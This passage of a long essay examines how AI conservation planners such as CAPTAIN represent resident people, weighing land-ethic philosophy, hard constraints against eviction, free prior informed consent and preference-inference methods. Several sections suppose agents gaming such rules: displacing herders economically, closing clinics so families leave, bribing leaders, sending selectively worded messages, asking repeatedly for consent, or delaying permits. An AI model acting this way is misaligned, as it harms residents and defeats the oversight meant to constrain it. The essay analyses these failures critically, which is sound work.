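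Managers can avoid most of this by judging a change by its effects rather than by how new it is. A limit on bare soil applies equally to a herder on foot and a herder on a motorbike. If shotguns would wipe out the monkeys, managers and hunters could agree on a minimum population and let the hunters decide how to stay above it.

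## How do AI tools for conservation planning represent people?

Planning software accounts for hunters only if its designers have represented them as data, and hunters can't bargain with it as they can with a park manager over guns and monkeys. CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial Intelligence) learns by trial and error which places to protect. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) describes its original design. CAPTAIN recommends areas, and people decide what to do with the recommendations.

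### People as disturbance and cost

CAPTAIN trains in a simulated landscape, a grid of cells in which individuals of many species reproduce, spread and die. Human disturbance, such as logging or trawling, raises the death rate of sensitive species and reduces the number of individuals a cell can hold. At each step the agent surveys the landscape and protects one block of cells, called a protection unit, if its budget allows.

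The state has seven components, including disturbance, the cost of protection and the remaining budget. The software condenses them into a few features for each unit, such as how many of its species have no protection elsewhere, how many are rare, and how much of the remaining budget protecting the unit would use. A small neural network converts these features into a probability for each unit, and the trained agent protects the unit with the highest probability.

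The reward is the total value of the species that survive to the end of the simulation. If every species has the same value, the agent learns to minimise extinctions. Users can instead value species by timber price or evolutionary distinctiveness, or make the reward equal to the area protected.

The protect action resets disturbance in a unit to "an arbitrarily low level" and stops it from rising again. The model doesn't represent how this happens. A government could close a logging concession, pay herders to keep fewer animals, or evict the herders, and the simulated species would respond in the same way.

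The model represents people as a disturbance that harms species and a cost that uses up the budget. The reward has no term for how many people live in a unit, whether they agree to its protection or where they would go. The agent can help a species only by bringing human disturbance close to zero, so its action creates a pristine state even though the reward doesn't require one. An inhabited unit would still score well if its species survived.

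### Cheap land and rare species

Silvestro and colleagues tested each objective in 250 simulations. An agent that could survey every species at every step protected 26% more species on average than a policy that picked units at random. With cruder records, like those volunteers collect, the improvement was still 24.9%.

The agent that maximised protected area chose the cheapest cells. It protected 27.6% more cells than the random policy, but its species losses were 13.6% higher. Silvestro and colleagues conclude that area is a bad substitute for biodiversity, which is a problem for governments trying to protect 30% of their land by 2030.

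The area objective might be safer for residents than the species objective. CAPTAIN's costs rise with disturbance, so an agent that buys only the cheapest land will mostly avoid farms and towns. The CAPTAIN paper acknowledges that protecting land nobody wants to exploit may reduce conflict. An agent rewarded for saving species has a reason to buy some expensive land too, because threatened species sometimes live among people. The objective that is better for wildlife can therefore put more pressure on inhabited land.

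### The Madagascar test

Silvestro and colleagues also applied CAPTAIN to real data on 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar, across 22,394 units of 25 square kilometres each. The data came from *Selecting priority areas for the conservation of endemic trees species* (Carrasco, Price and colleagues, 2020), which lists illegal logging, forest degradation and slash-and-burn farming among the threats. The cost of protecting a unit was proportional to its disturbance. The agent's target was to protect at least 10% of every species' range, but its budget covered at most 10% of the units, even if it chose only the cheapest.

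The researchers assumed that disturbance had already eliminated some trees. If a species has sensitivity d and a unit has disturbance D, both between 0 and 1, the species is still present with probability

1 − d × D

The sensitivities were drawn at random, with an average of 0.5. A unit with D = 0.8 would therefore keep about 60% of its expected species and cost eight times as much as a unit with D = 0.1, which would keep about 95%. If both could originally support the same number of species, the less disturbed unit would provide about 13 times as many species for the same money. This gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid farmland.

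CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68% of 50 runs. Marxan, the most widely used program of this kind, did so in at most 2%. Marxan looks for the cheapest set of units that meets fixed targets. It uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a plan and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck. In this test, Marxan also represented people only through cost. But its usual task ends once every species has its target share, so a bigger budget would not by itself lead it to choose more land. CAPTAIN tries to save as much as it can with whatever budget it has. (For the comparison, the researchers gave Marxan a budget limit too.)

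A high cost can keep the agent away from inhabited land even if its goal gives no value to the residents. Suppose that protecting a grazed unit in the valley costs 6 and protecting an ungrazed one costs 1. An agent with a budget of 5 can't protect the herders' land, but raising the budget to 10 lets it do so, although nothing about the herders has changed. This cost corresponds to K, the one-time cost in the earlier model of removal and upkeep. The example has nothing corresponding to v, the continuing value of having the residents there.

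Another problem is that the cost reflects how much people have altered the land, or what a planner would have to pay for it, rather than what the residents would lose. A forest used by foragers such as the Batwa would have many species and little disturbance, so protecting it would rate as low in cost and high in benefit. If planners used real land prices instead, people without legal title might cost almost nothing to displace. Either way, people who have lived on the land for centuries without altering it much or holding deeds to it get the least protection.

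### What the restoration version leaves out

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, November 2026) describes a version of CAPTAIN for restoring damaged land and comes close to mentioning relocation. It states that the cost of restoring a cell could include "displacing or removing the cause of disturbance". The disturbance in a cell disappears as soon as the agent selects that cell, though according to the paper users could model a gradual decline.

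In the simulations, the agent restored 100 cells at each of 30 steps, about 30% of the land in total. Cost carried half the weight in its reward, and carbon and biodiversity shared the other half. The agent could therefore choose cheaper cells, but it could not restore fewer of them.

The researchers did include one safeguard in the simulations by barring the agent from the costliest 5% of cells, partly because restoring them might mean displacing people from inhabited areas. No gain in carbon or species can override this limit. But the costliest cells tend to be the most disturbed, so the limit would protect a city much more reliably than a grazed valley.

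The authors suggest that users working with real places could measure disturbance with an index of human footprint. The valley scored 7.7 out of 50 on the Human Footprint, which becomes 0.15 on CAPTAIN's scale from 0 to 1. That would hardly put it among the costliest 5%. The herders' presence alone would also count as disturbance.

The model also can't represent residents who help wildlife. It calculates the number of individuals of a species in a cell as

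N(new) = min(N(old) × (1 − S × δ) × G + I, K)

where S is the species' sensitivity, δ the disturbance, G the growth rate, I the number of arrivals from other cells, and K the most individuals the cell could hold in its undisturbed state. (This K has nothing to do with the cost of removal.) Since S and δ lie between 0 and 1, disturbance can reduce a population or leave it unchanged, but never increase it. Around Kiwirrkurra, bilbies seem to have survived better where people hunted and lit small fires. A user could set δ to zero for those hunters, which would make them harmless, but the equation has no way to make them useful.

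### A shoreline in Malawi

Another planner assigns positive value to cropland and built-up land. Yao (2026), in *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, trained an agent to rearrange land use in a 25-by-25-kilometre area on the lake's western shore. Crops cover 24.5% of the area and buildings 7.9%. Each action converts up to a fifth of a 500-metre-wide cell from one use to another. The reward depends on estimates of how much each type of land contributes to human well-being, rescaled from 0 to 1: crops 0.29, built-up land 0.26, trees 0.21, rangeland 0.16 and bare ground 0.

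Buildings therefore score higher than forest. When Yao removed all the terms for spatial arrangement, the agent expanded built-up land aggressively. So an environmental planner need not treat people as damage. In the main experiment, however, the agent turned rangeland into cropland because cropland scored higher. In the valley, the same change could displace the herders without producing any wilderness.

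The incentives reverse beside the lake. The reward penalizes crops and buildings next to water and gives a bonus for trees there, so the agent replaced some shoreline fields and buildings with forest. The reward subtracts nothing for these conversions, neither the cost of demolishing a house or compensating its owner nor the loss to a family that fishes from the shore.

Yao compared the trained agent with a simple search that always took the best next step. On 24 test grids, the search achieved an average gain of 12.95, against 8.50 for the agent. It also reduced the waterside penalty to zero by leaving no crops or buildings next to water. The trained agent left some, apparently because it was a worse optimiser. A planner that performed better on this reward would clear the shore more thoroughly, although Yao offers the system as a way to explore scenarios, and nobody has to follow its map.

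### Who decides what the model leaves out

A third group has worked on making CAPTAIN faster. *Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) replaces its training method with one that can assign credit to individual decisions. The group tested it on New Zealand marine data with 583 species and enough budget to protect 17,000 cells. Training took about 19 hours, compared with 58 for the old method when both chose 50 cells at a time, but the results were no better. The new method left 15 species in the three threatened categories, compared with 11 under the old method and 102 without any protection.

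Another variant also left 15 species threatened, but its map differed from the other two by 48%. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. Still, if very different maps can protect about the same number of species, planners may often be able to spare inhabited places at little cost to wildlife. The software would need some reason to prefer those maps. (Nobody lives in the marine cells, but people who fish there could lose their livelihoods, which would be economic displacement.)

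Quintero Ossa and colleagues state that turning a recommendation into a protected area involves "legal, political, and stakeholder processes the model does not represent", and that the software should inform human decision-makers, not replace them. Silvestro, CAPTAIN's lead developer, had earlier said in *We built an AI tool to help set priorities for conservation* (2024) that the cultural value of land and the fair distribution of resources were matters for people to consider.

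In this division of labour, much of the decision comes before the people join in. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* that whoever defines the states, actions and rewards shapes which policies seem possible. In their example of a fishery, one designer might describe it by the size of one fish stock and let the agent set an annual catch. Another designer who included the wider ecosystem and society, or let the agent close different areas at different times, would get different advice. Likewise, officials in the valley who start from a CAPTAIN map will discuss which squares to protect, and may never discuss whether protection should exclude grazing.

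*Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (Xu, Rolf and colleagues, 2023) recommends checking plans for consequences that a model missed, including harm to marginalised groups. This is good advice, but the plan doesn't show who lives in each square, so officials would need that information from another source.

### Adding residents' feedback

CAPTAIN's developers have proposed a way to bring residents into the calculation. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, in *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, would add a human term to the biological reward and multiply it by a weight, α. This is one of several ways an agent might learn what residents want. The proposal, revised in August 2026, describes three kinds of feedback:

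- Residents compare two plans and say which they prefer. A Bradley–Terry model then gives each plan a score r, so that the chance of someone preferring plan 1 is exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)). If two-thirds of the herders prefer plan 1, its score is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69.
- Residents mark places such as sacred sites and traditional hunting grounds. The software smooths these marks into a map layer that raises or lowers the reward for acting there.
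- Residents answer surveys in their own words, and a language model converts the answers into numbers.

The agent would first propose a plan from biological and cost data, then revise it after hearing from residents, and repeat this until the plan was satisfactory.

The first version of *Reconciling top-down conservation priorities with bottom-up local needs* (Silvestro, Goria and Antonelli, November 2025) had no procedure for handling disagreements between groups of residents. The revision warns of "elite capture", in which the most vocal, accessible or digitally skilled people dominate the feedback. Planners could give extra weight to vulnerable or previously displaced groups, but a weighted average can still sacrifice one group to please another. The revision therefore favours judging each plan by how well it serves its worst-served group, and choosing the plan that scores highest.

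Suppose, with invented scores from 0 to 1, that the valley's managers have two plans and give the towns and the herders equal weight.

| Plan | Towns downstream | Herders | Average | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the high pasture | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| Rest each pasture in turn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Closing the pasture scores best on average, while resting each pasture in turn scores best under the worst-served rule. The paper suggests using the software to produce several options for public discussion when no plan is acceptable to everyone.

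The paper also proposes testing the software on simulated stakeholders before asking real people for their time. Language models would play local officials or community representatives, which would show how much feedback it takes to change a plan and what happens when feedback conflicts. The paper stresses that this is "never" a substitute for consulting residents, partly because commercial models learn from data in which Indigenous knowledge is scarce or missing. An agency with a deadline might still be tempted to stop after the simulation.

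### A weight is not a veto

The proposal has no field results yet. Nobody has shown that its scores would match what residents care about, or that officials would accept a plan that gave up some biodiversity for residents' benefit.

Even if the method works as intended, residents' claims remain something to trade. Suppose evicting the herders scores 10 for biodiversity and 0 for the herders, while resting the pastures scores 8 and 0.5. If the herders are the worst-served group and their score is the human term, the agent will rest the pastures only if

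8 + 0.5α > 10

which means α must be above 4. With α = 3, the herders lose their homes despite having made exactly the same objections. If ecologists then find a rare plant that raises the score for eviction to 12, α has to be above 8. The proposal allows any α from zero upwards and suggests trying different values to explore the trade-offs, so whoever settles on the final value has a great deal of power over the herders.

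The worst-served rule helps only groups on the list, which planners draw up beforehand. They could easily miss herders who were away with their animals at the time. Planners can also include too many groups. Silvestro and colleagues point out that hunter-gatherers, informal miners and extractive industries may all use the same area. A mining company that disliked every plan could be the worst-served group, and the agent would then adjust the plan to suit the company. The rule also works only if scores from different groups are comparable, and it gives each group a reason to exaggerate its dissatisfaction.

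Map layers have a different weakness. They record where people used the land when they were surveyed, but herders may need another pasture in a drought. A layer that keeps a sacred grove out of a reserve also doesn't guarantee that the people who worship there can keep living nearby. Residents comparing two plans would need to know what protection involved, since the same "protect" action could represent a grazing payment or an eviction.

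No resident can refuse a plan under this proposal. The proposal mentions that communities may want stronger property rights in return for accepting restrictions, but it would include this in the human term, as one consideration among others. A veto would have to remove an option from the agent's choices, whatever its score. The software can already exclude options in this way. CAPTAIN's restoration agent can't select the most costly cells, and the Lake Malawi agent can't convert a wetland, although it can convert built-up land.

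## Would a rule against removing people be enough?

A veto for residents would have to outrank the agent's score. Environmental philosophers debated whether duties to people outrank duties to the land long before anyone could build the answer into software. The debate started with an essay by the American forester and ecologist Aldo Leopold.

Leopold (1949), in *The Land Ethic*, proposed widening the moral community to include soils, waters, plants and animals. Each person would become a "plain member and citizen" of the land instead of its conqueror. He judged an act by whether it helps to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the biotic community, meaning all the living things in a place and its soil and water. He wanted wild things to continue in a natural state "at least in spots", but he wasn't asking anyone to empty the countryside, and he expected the farmers who owned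 the land to do much of the work of looking after it.

### From deer to people

Critics thought his rule would justify getting rid of people anyway. J. Baird Callicott, in *The land ethic*, restates their argument before answering it. Step by step, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An act is right if it tends to preserve the biotic community, and wrong if it tends otherwise.
2. People are ordinary members of that community, so the rule applies to them as it does to deer.
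3. When deer become so numerous that they threaten the community, managers ought to shoot some of them.
4. More than six billion people threaten the community too.
5. So it is right to reduce the human population by whatever means necessary, and wrong not to.

William Aiken drew this conclusion in 1984, writing that "massive human diebacks would be good" and that people would have a duty to eliminate 90% of their own numbers. He was describing what he thought the view implied, and Hassan (2021) reports in *Inherit the Wasteland* that he called the view "extreme eco-holism". A year earlier, the animal rights philosopher Tom Regan had objected that the land ethic would sacrifice individuals for the good of the whole, which he called "environmental fascism".

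The argument works only if step 1 covers all of morality. An objective with a term only for the forest has the same defect, since it leaves out everything else that matters.

An argument for evicting the herders from the valley can rest on much weaker claims than Aiken's. Step 4 becomes the claim that 1,200 herders and their animals threaten the valley's plants, and step 5 becomes moving them elsewhere. Mass killing is so repellent that it discredits the premises that lead to it. But governments routinely resettle people with compensation, so a reader could follow this argument to its end without noticing anything wrong.

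Hassan's definition of ecofascism covers this milder case. He uses the word for the view that states should restrict people's fundamental rights to the extent that exercising them harms the environment. Ecofascism in this sense comes in degrees, and one of his examples is restricting where people may live in newly protected areas. NYU Press' *Ecofascism* defines the term more narrowly, as an authoritarian regime whose major goal is protecting nature, and says that no such regime has yet existed.

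Hassan also summarises an argument by Eric Katz that the danger depends on how one pictures the whole. In a community, the members matter individually as well as the whole, but in something more like an organism, only the whole matters, and one may replace any part with something that does the same job. An agent that used drones in place of the people who burn spinifex would be treating the desert as an organism.

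### Callicott's two rules

Callicott replies that Leopold never meant the land ethic to replace older duties. Leopold called the stages of ethics "accretions", or additions. A person who becomes a citizen of a republic still has duties to their family, and in the same way, a person with duties to the land must still respect human rights. This position is softer than the one in Callicott's early essay *Animal Liberation* (1980), which made the good of the biotic community the ultimate measure of right and wrong.

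Different sets of duties can conflict, so Callicott adds two rules for ranking them. The closeness rule gives priority to duties from older and more intimate communities, such as a family. The strength rule gives priority to duties that protect stronger interests. He applies the closeness rule first, then checks whether the strength rule confirms or reverses the result.

He illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man in occupied France who must either stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. Closeness is a reason to stay with her, but strength reverses this, because the existence of France is at stake, while his mother would suffer despair. But if she were Jewish and needed him to hide her from the Nazis, her life would be at stake, and he should stay.

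Callicott's main environmental case is the northern spotted owl, which depended on old forests in the American Northwest that loggers were cutting down. Closeness favours the loggers, who are fellow human beings. Strength favours the owl and the forest, because the owl faces extinction and the forest faces destruction, while the loggers would lose jobs and a way of life. In *My Reply*, Callicott calls these "nonvital interests" and says that governments should compensate and retrain the loggers. If saving the trees meant killing the loggers, he would side with the loggers.

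In the valley, these rules clearly forbid killing the herders. They also forbid moving them merely to get more trees or a better view, since the land has no comparably strong interest at stake. The rules would have prohibited many past evictions. But suppose an ecologist reports that the herds are destroying the last population of a rare plant. The reasoning about the owl would then let the managers evict all 1,200 herders, provided they paid for it.

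Much depends on what sort of interest the herders have in staying. Callicott thinks adequate substitutes exist for the loggers' work and way of life. He also ranks food, shelter, clothing and education among the bare necessities, which count for more than luxuries. When the Batwa lost their forest, they lost most of these, and no government offered them another forest to replace it. His rules might protect them if whoever applied the rules classified the loss correctly, but an official who wanted the land would have an incentive to classify it as a change of job, like the loggers'.

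The closeness rule has problems too. *On Callicott’s Second-Order Principles* (2005) objects that it doesn't settle which communities come first, because Callicott never explains clearly how to identify and compare them. For example, age and intimacy can rank communities differently. The valley's grassland may be far older than the country that governs it, but most citizens of that country would feel closer to each other than to the grassland.

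Callicott has also changed the summary rule, since ecologists no longer think that nature tends towards a stable balance. In his version, an act is right when it disturbs the biotic community "only at normal spatial and temporal scales". This should allow people to burn small patches and move on, but it might not allow herders to graze a whole valley every summer, because he objects to widespread and regular human disturbances. He defends conservation on inhabited land, but he also wants reserves relatively free of people for animals, such as wolves, that fit badly into places people use.

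Other philosophers object that such replies rescue the land ethic by giving up its holism, the idea that value belongs to the whole. Hassan reports that they think defenders must either give up holism or accept that the good of the whole can override important human interests. Anyone designing an agent needn't worry about this dilemma, because an objective can combine rules from several moral theories as long as the agent can follow them.

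### A limit that no score can override

The simplest way to put the priority of human duties into a specification is a hard constraint, meaning a limit that the agent must respect however much it would gain by breaking it. If H(a) is the number of people whom action a would force out of the valley, the agent has to

maximise score(a), choosing only among actions with H(a) = 0

This is stricter than Callicott's position, because his strength rule can reverse the priority given to people. It is closer to a proposal by his critic Kristin Shrader-Frechette, who ranked strong human rights above duties to the environment, and those duties above weak human interests. A designer who followed her would still have to decide whether staying in the valley was a strong right or a weak interest.

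A hard constraint solves two problems from the earlier models. A sufficiently patient agent will accept any finite one-off penalty for removing people, and an agent that maximises a weighted sum could come to favour eviction when a rare plant is discovered. Neither problem arises if removal isn't among the agent's options.

The rule should restrict what the agent does rather than give it a number to minimise. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished limits on a person's own conduct from the goal of reducing rights violations overall in 1974. An agent trying to minimise evictions might evict 50 people to stop a landlord from evicting 200. It might also prevent families from leaving when they want to. The restriction avoids both, but it would allow the agent to wait, as the African Parks Foundation did at Nechisar, while somebody else emptied the valley.

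In practice, nobody can be certain that H(a) is zero. Any decision about roads or permits might lead a family to leave, so designers would probably accept a small risk. If they allow a 1% risk for each decision, and the agent makes 300 independent decisions at that limit, the chance that at least one forces somebody out is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole programme.

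### Three ways round a ban

Under the managers' original scoring, a ban on removal would also change very little. The agent could still get 95 of the 100 points by crowding the herders into five squares, so it would lose only five points and would still have a reason to do everything short of eviction.

Economic displacement is the most obvious gap. The agent could close the high pasture, leaving every herder at home but with nowhere to graze their animals. Brockington and Igoe point out that closing an area also pushes the activity elsewhere, so the herders might overgraze a neighbour's land or move to a town to look for work. The managers could add a second constraint that protects the pasture people live from. If the herders need 45 of the 100 squares (an invented figure), the agent could score at most 55, compared with 95 when only the houses are protected. Managers who want a high score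 will be tempted to protect only the houses.

The agent could also make people want to leave. At Ngorongoro, the authorities downgraded the hospital while promoting a relocation they called voluntary. If ten families leave the valley in a normal year and 40 leave in the year after its clinic closes, the closure probably drove out about 30, but nobody could say which 30. A rule against forcing people out would not be broken, because no single departure would involve force. A cap on the number of departures would cover this case, but it would give the agent a reason to stop people from leaving. It seems better to protect the services themselves, for instance by forbidding the agent to let the valley's clinic and school fall below the standard in similar places outside the reserve.

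A third gap is the definition of "resident". Many of the herders spend only part of the year in the valley. If officials draw up the register in January, when 700 herders are in the lowlands, the rule protects only the other 500. An agent that administers the register could shrink the protected group further by asking for documents that herders don't have. A rule against removing residents also does nothing for people whom an earlier government removed. An agent could keep the Batwa out of Kahuzi-Biega permanently without breaking such a rule, because they would no longer count as residents.

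A broader definition would include anyone who uses the land in any season, with or without a title, and anyone forced off it in the past. This would produce competing claims, some of them false. Managers could treat each claimant as protected until someone disproves the claim, so that a mistake delays the project rather than depriving a family of its pasture.

### Free, prior and informed consent

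Requiring free, prior and informed consent is a stronger constraint, because the people affected decide whether a plan would harm them too much. This requirement has a basis in international law, mainly as a right of Indigenous peoples.

The International Labour Organization's Convention 169, adopted in 1989, binds the roughly two dozen countries that have ratified it. It allows governments to relocate Indigenous and tribal peoples only as an exceptional measure, with their free and informed consent. But if the people refuse, a government may still relocate them after following procedures set out in national law, such as a public inquiry. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) has no such exception. Its Article 10 bans forcible removal and requires consent, agreement on fair compensation and, where possible, the option of return. The declaration is not a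 treaty, so it isn't binding in itself.

The declaration's wording is weaker for economic displacement. For projects that affect Indigenous land without relocating anyone, Article 32 requires states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, and lawyers disagree about whether a state may proceed without it. Regional bodies have sometimes gone further. In 2010, ruling on Kenya's eviction of the Endorois to create a game reserve around Lake Bogoria, the African Commission held that a state must obtain consent for projects with a major impact on a people's territory.

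Each word in the phrase adds a requirement:

- Free means without threats, bribes or manipulation. The valley's clinic must stay open whichever way the herders vote.
- Prior means before anyone has taken the decision, with enough time for people to discuss it in their own way. If the herders disperse in autumn, the managers can't give them until Christmas.
- Informed means that people know what will happen, for how long, who will benefit and whether anyone can undo it. A map that marks their pasture "protected" tells them almost nothing. The Tharu villagers who agreed that leaving Chitwan would improve their lives had not expected poor soil and a three-hour walk to water.
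- Consent means a decision by the group, through institutions it accepts, with a real possibility of saying no. Silence or attendance at a meeting doesn't count.

A specification would bar the agent from any plan that takes people's land until those people had agreed to it. This addresses the weakness in Callicott's treatment of the loggers, because the people who would have to live with a substitute decide whether it is adequate. It also handles past evictions better, because Article 28 of the declaration gives Indigenous peoples a right to redress for land taken without their consent.

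But governments often dispute who is Indigenous. Tanzania does not recognise the Maasai as an Indigenous people in this legal sense, and the tenants whom Joseph Damer moved out of sight in Dorset would not have qualified either. The valley's managers could still offer the same protection to every resident, whether or not the law requires it.

A consent requirement also gives the agent an incentive to influence the herders' answer, because its decisions can affect that answer and the answer now affects its score. It might pay a few leaders, or choose to negotiate with whichever council seems most likely to agree. One of the twelve Maasai elders who signed away the Serengeti said that the alternative was forcible eviction. An agent that runs on a language model could write each household a different message that was accurate but left out whatever might put that household off.

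The agent could also keep asking. If each request has a 10% chance of success, ten independent requests have a 65% chance of at least one yes (1 − 0.9^10). If the agent can ask again after every refusal but people can never withdraw their consent, it will very probably get consent eventually. Managers could require a gap of several years before anyone reopens a question, and let people withdraw their consent until the work starts. They should also give the job of seeking consent to someone who gains nothing from the answer.

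Payment is harder to judge, because fair compensation and a bribe can be the same amount of money. A reasonable test is whether everyone who stands to lose is paid, and whether people who refuse the payment are no worse off than before.

### The case against putting people first

All these safeguards protect people. Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right values, think the field already pays too little attention to anything else. *AI Needs Biospheric Ethics* argues that a system aligned only with human values may harm animals and ecosystems. It proposes a minimal rule that AI should not harm the biosphere, defined as all life on Earth understood as interdependent. Its main argument is that harming the biosphere harms people, so anyone who wants AI not to harm people should accept the rule.

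Human-centred ethics does contain indirect reasons of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* notes that it can condemn environmental destruction because human well-being depends on a sustainable environment. This is a good reason to protect a river that supplies a town, but it gives little protection to a beetle that nobody uses or has heard of. If the beetle matters for its own sake, the objective needs a separate term for it.

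*AI Needs Biospheric Ethics* admits that an AI system with duties to the biosphere might harm people because people damage it. It answers that people are part of the biosphere, so a ban on harming the whole could cover them. This protection seems too weak, because deer are also part of the biosphere, and the paper says that death is a normal part of the biosphere's cycles. Being part of the biosphere protects a person no better here than membership did in step 2 of the argument against Leopold.

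The paper's rule is still much safer for the herders than a goal of restoring their valley. It forbids the agent to do damage and doesn't reward it for improving anything, so the agent has no reason to interfere with their grazing. The paper also warns against using AI to optimise ecosystems that people barely understand. It suggests having a language model speak for animals and ecosystems in legal proceedings, which would give the beetle a representative without giving an agent power over grazing permits.

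An agent that cared only about people wouldn't necessarily keep the herders safe. If grazing worsened floods in the towns downstream, the agent might evict 1,200 herders to protect 50,000 townspeople. Hassan similarly argues that the longer governments delay cutting emissions, the more coercion they may eventually need, even if they value only human survival.

Strong protections can also block measures most people want. If each of the 1,200 herders had a personal veto and a one in 1,000 chance of objecting to a given plan, at least one would object about 70% of the time (1 − 0.999^1200). Collective consent avoids this, and the World Bank's standard on Indigenous peoples explicitly allows consent without unanimity. But a majority could then vote to give up the homes of a minority. Managers could ask for the group's consent before closing a shared pasture, and for each household's consent before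 moving it from its home.

Leaving the rules entirely to the people on the land can fail, as Leopold saw in Wisconsin. In 1937 the state offered farmers free technical help and specialised machinery if they would write their own land-use rules, which would have the force of law. After a decade, no county had written any. Farmers had adopted the profitable practices and ignored those that mainly helped their neighbours, such as keeping cows off steep slopes. Brockington and Igoe, who have documented the harm that evictions do, also think that conservation that provoked no protest would probably not be doing its job.

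The Wisconsin case is a reason not to let landowners decide everything, but it doesn't show that anyone needed to remove the farmers. A farmer who has to keep cows off a steep slope loses some grass, which is far less serious than losing the farm and the livelihood it provides. The valley's managers could likewise impose modest limits on grazing after an ordinary public consultation, and require consent for any limit that would leave a household unable to live from its animals. The herders might still refuse a plan that would have saved the rare plant. If they only said no, the agent wouldn't know whether they objected to the fence, the payment or the date, or what they would have accepted instead.

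## Can an agent take account of what residents want to do in a place?

An agent could learn more from how the herders live than from a vote. Researchers have designed agents that infer what people want from the state of a place, are rewarded partly for other people's prospects, try to keep people's options open, or learn their objective from people while working. The experiments used small grids and a building game, so any conclusion about the valley is extrapolated from them.

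### A clear path as evidence

Roads worsen a place's score on the Human Footprint, and a path lowers a square's score on the managers' own count. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) treat such traces as clues to what people want. They argue that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot starts work there.

Suppose a footpath has a 90% chance of being clear today if the herders want it and a 10% chance if they don't, because somebody has to cut back the plants every summer. If an agent initially thought both equally likely and then found the path clear, it should be 90% sure that the herders want it. The agent can't learn what they want from a boulder too heavy to move, because the boulder would be there either way.

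The method imagines a person, Alice, who acted in the place for T steps before the robot arrived. She nearly always chose well when a choice mattered to her, and almost at random when it didn't. Her reward is a weighted sum of features such as the number of broken vases. The robot looks for the weights θ that make the state she left behind, s0, most likely:

θ* = argmax ln p(s0 | θ)

Here p(s0 | θ) is the total probability of all past courses of action that end in s0. The robot then acts on the inferred weights plus λ times the weights in its instructions, so a larger λ gives the instructions more influence.

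The inference method worked in five of six tests in small grid worlds. In one, a robot told only to reach a door walked around a vase, inferring that Alice cared about it because she would probably have broken it by then otherwise. In another, a robot with no instructions found two apples in a basket and picked more. A test for interference used a toy train running round a track. An agent penalized for any difference from the starting state broke the train at once to keep it in the same place, as in the sushi problem. The inference method left the train running, because no particular position of the train helped to explain what Alice had done.

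In the sixth test, the vase stood somewhere Alice would never have gone, so the fact that it was intact was no evidence of her wishes, and the robot walked through it. The valley could easily have a similar place, such as a pasture the herders need only in a severe drought. If the agent assumes a history of ten years and the last such drought was twenty years ago, the pasture looks like land nobody wants. Assuming too long a history causes a different mistake. When the robot assumed that Alice had been working for 100 steps, two apples seemed so few that it concluded she didn't much care for them.

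The more serious worry is that the agent may obstruct residents who change their minds. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred reward "will usually prefer the status quo", though they were thinking of conflicts with the robot's own task. Suppose the agent infers from a row of stone huts that the herders want stone huts, and then two families decide to pull theirs down and build a clinic. The agent then has what Krakovna and colleagues call an interference incentive, because the huts will come down if it does nothing, and it gets more reward if it delays the building permit.

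Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot might tell Alice about conflicts and ask her what she wants, which would help here. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) made the method more practical in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* by having the agent learn to simulate the past. They reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. But even a perfect reconstruction of the past wouldn't reveal a decision the herders made this morning.

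The model also includes only one person, Alice. In a real valley, the herders, the managers and earlier governments have all changed the land, and the strongest party's changes are probably the clearest. An agent that took over Kahuzi-Biega might infer from the empty forest that Alice wanted no houses there, when in fact park guards had kept the Batwa out. In the herders' valley, the method gives the agent a reason to leave paths and huts alone. It protects the herders themselves less, since an agent can maintain a hut after its owners have gone.

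### Counting other people's prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other people's futures directly into the reward. While it works, the agent earns its ordinary task reward. When it finishes, in state s′, it also receives

γ × α × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Each V is a guess about how much reward someone else could expect from s′ onwards, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficient" α determines how much weight the agent gives to others' expected reward.

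A test of the idea used a grid world where two agents must each make a box in a factory with a single key. Every step carries a one-point penalty. In one version, both agents act at the same time, and the first receives α times the second's reward as they go along.

| α | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
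| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If α, the weight the first agent gives to the second agent's reward, is very low, the first agent leaves with the key. Returning it would reduce the first agent's score by one point and save the second agent 90, so the first agent returns it once α exceeds 1/90. Above 1, the first agent also lets the second go first, but this only moves eight points from the first agent to the second, so nearly all the benefit comes from raising α just above 1/90.

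That is encouraging for accidental harm, since an agent with a small α would probably not flood the winter pasture if it could free the river another way and score almost as well. Eviction is harder to prevent because the agent gains more from it. Emptying the valley raises the managers' original score by 60 points, so if the herders' combined loss is 600, α must be above 0.1 to prevent eviction. But nobody knows how to express the loss of a home in the same units as squares of clean mountain land, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues list this problem of scale among their limitations. If officials measured the loss by cash income, herders who eat most of what they produce would seem to lose very little.

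A high α can also leave other agents worse off. In another example, one agent has a garden on the shortest route to an exit and loses 20 points whenever somebody crosses it. The acting agent walks through the garden if it gives the gardener no weight, and goes around if the weight is 1. If the weight is 10, it uses 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way as well. An agent that cared ten times as much about hikers as about herders might build a similar fence across the valley.

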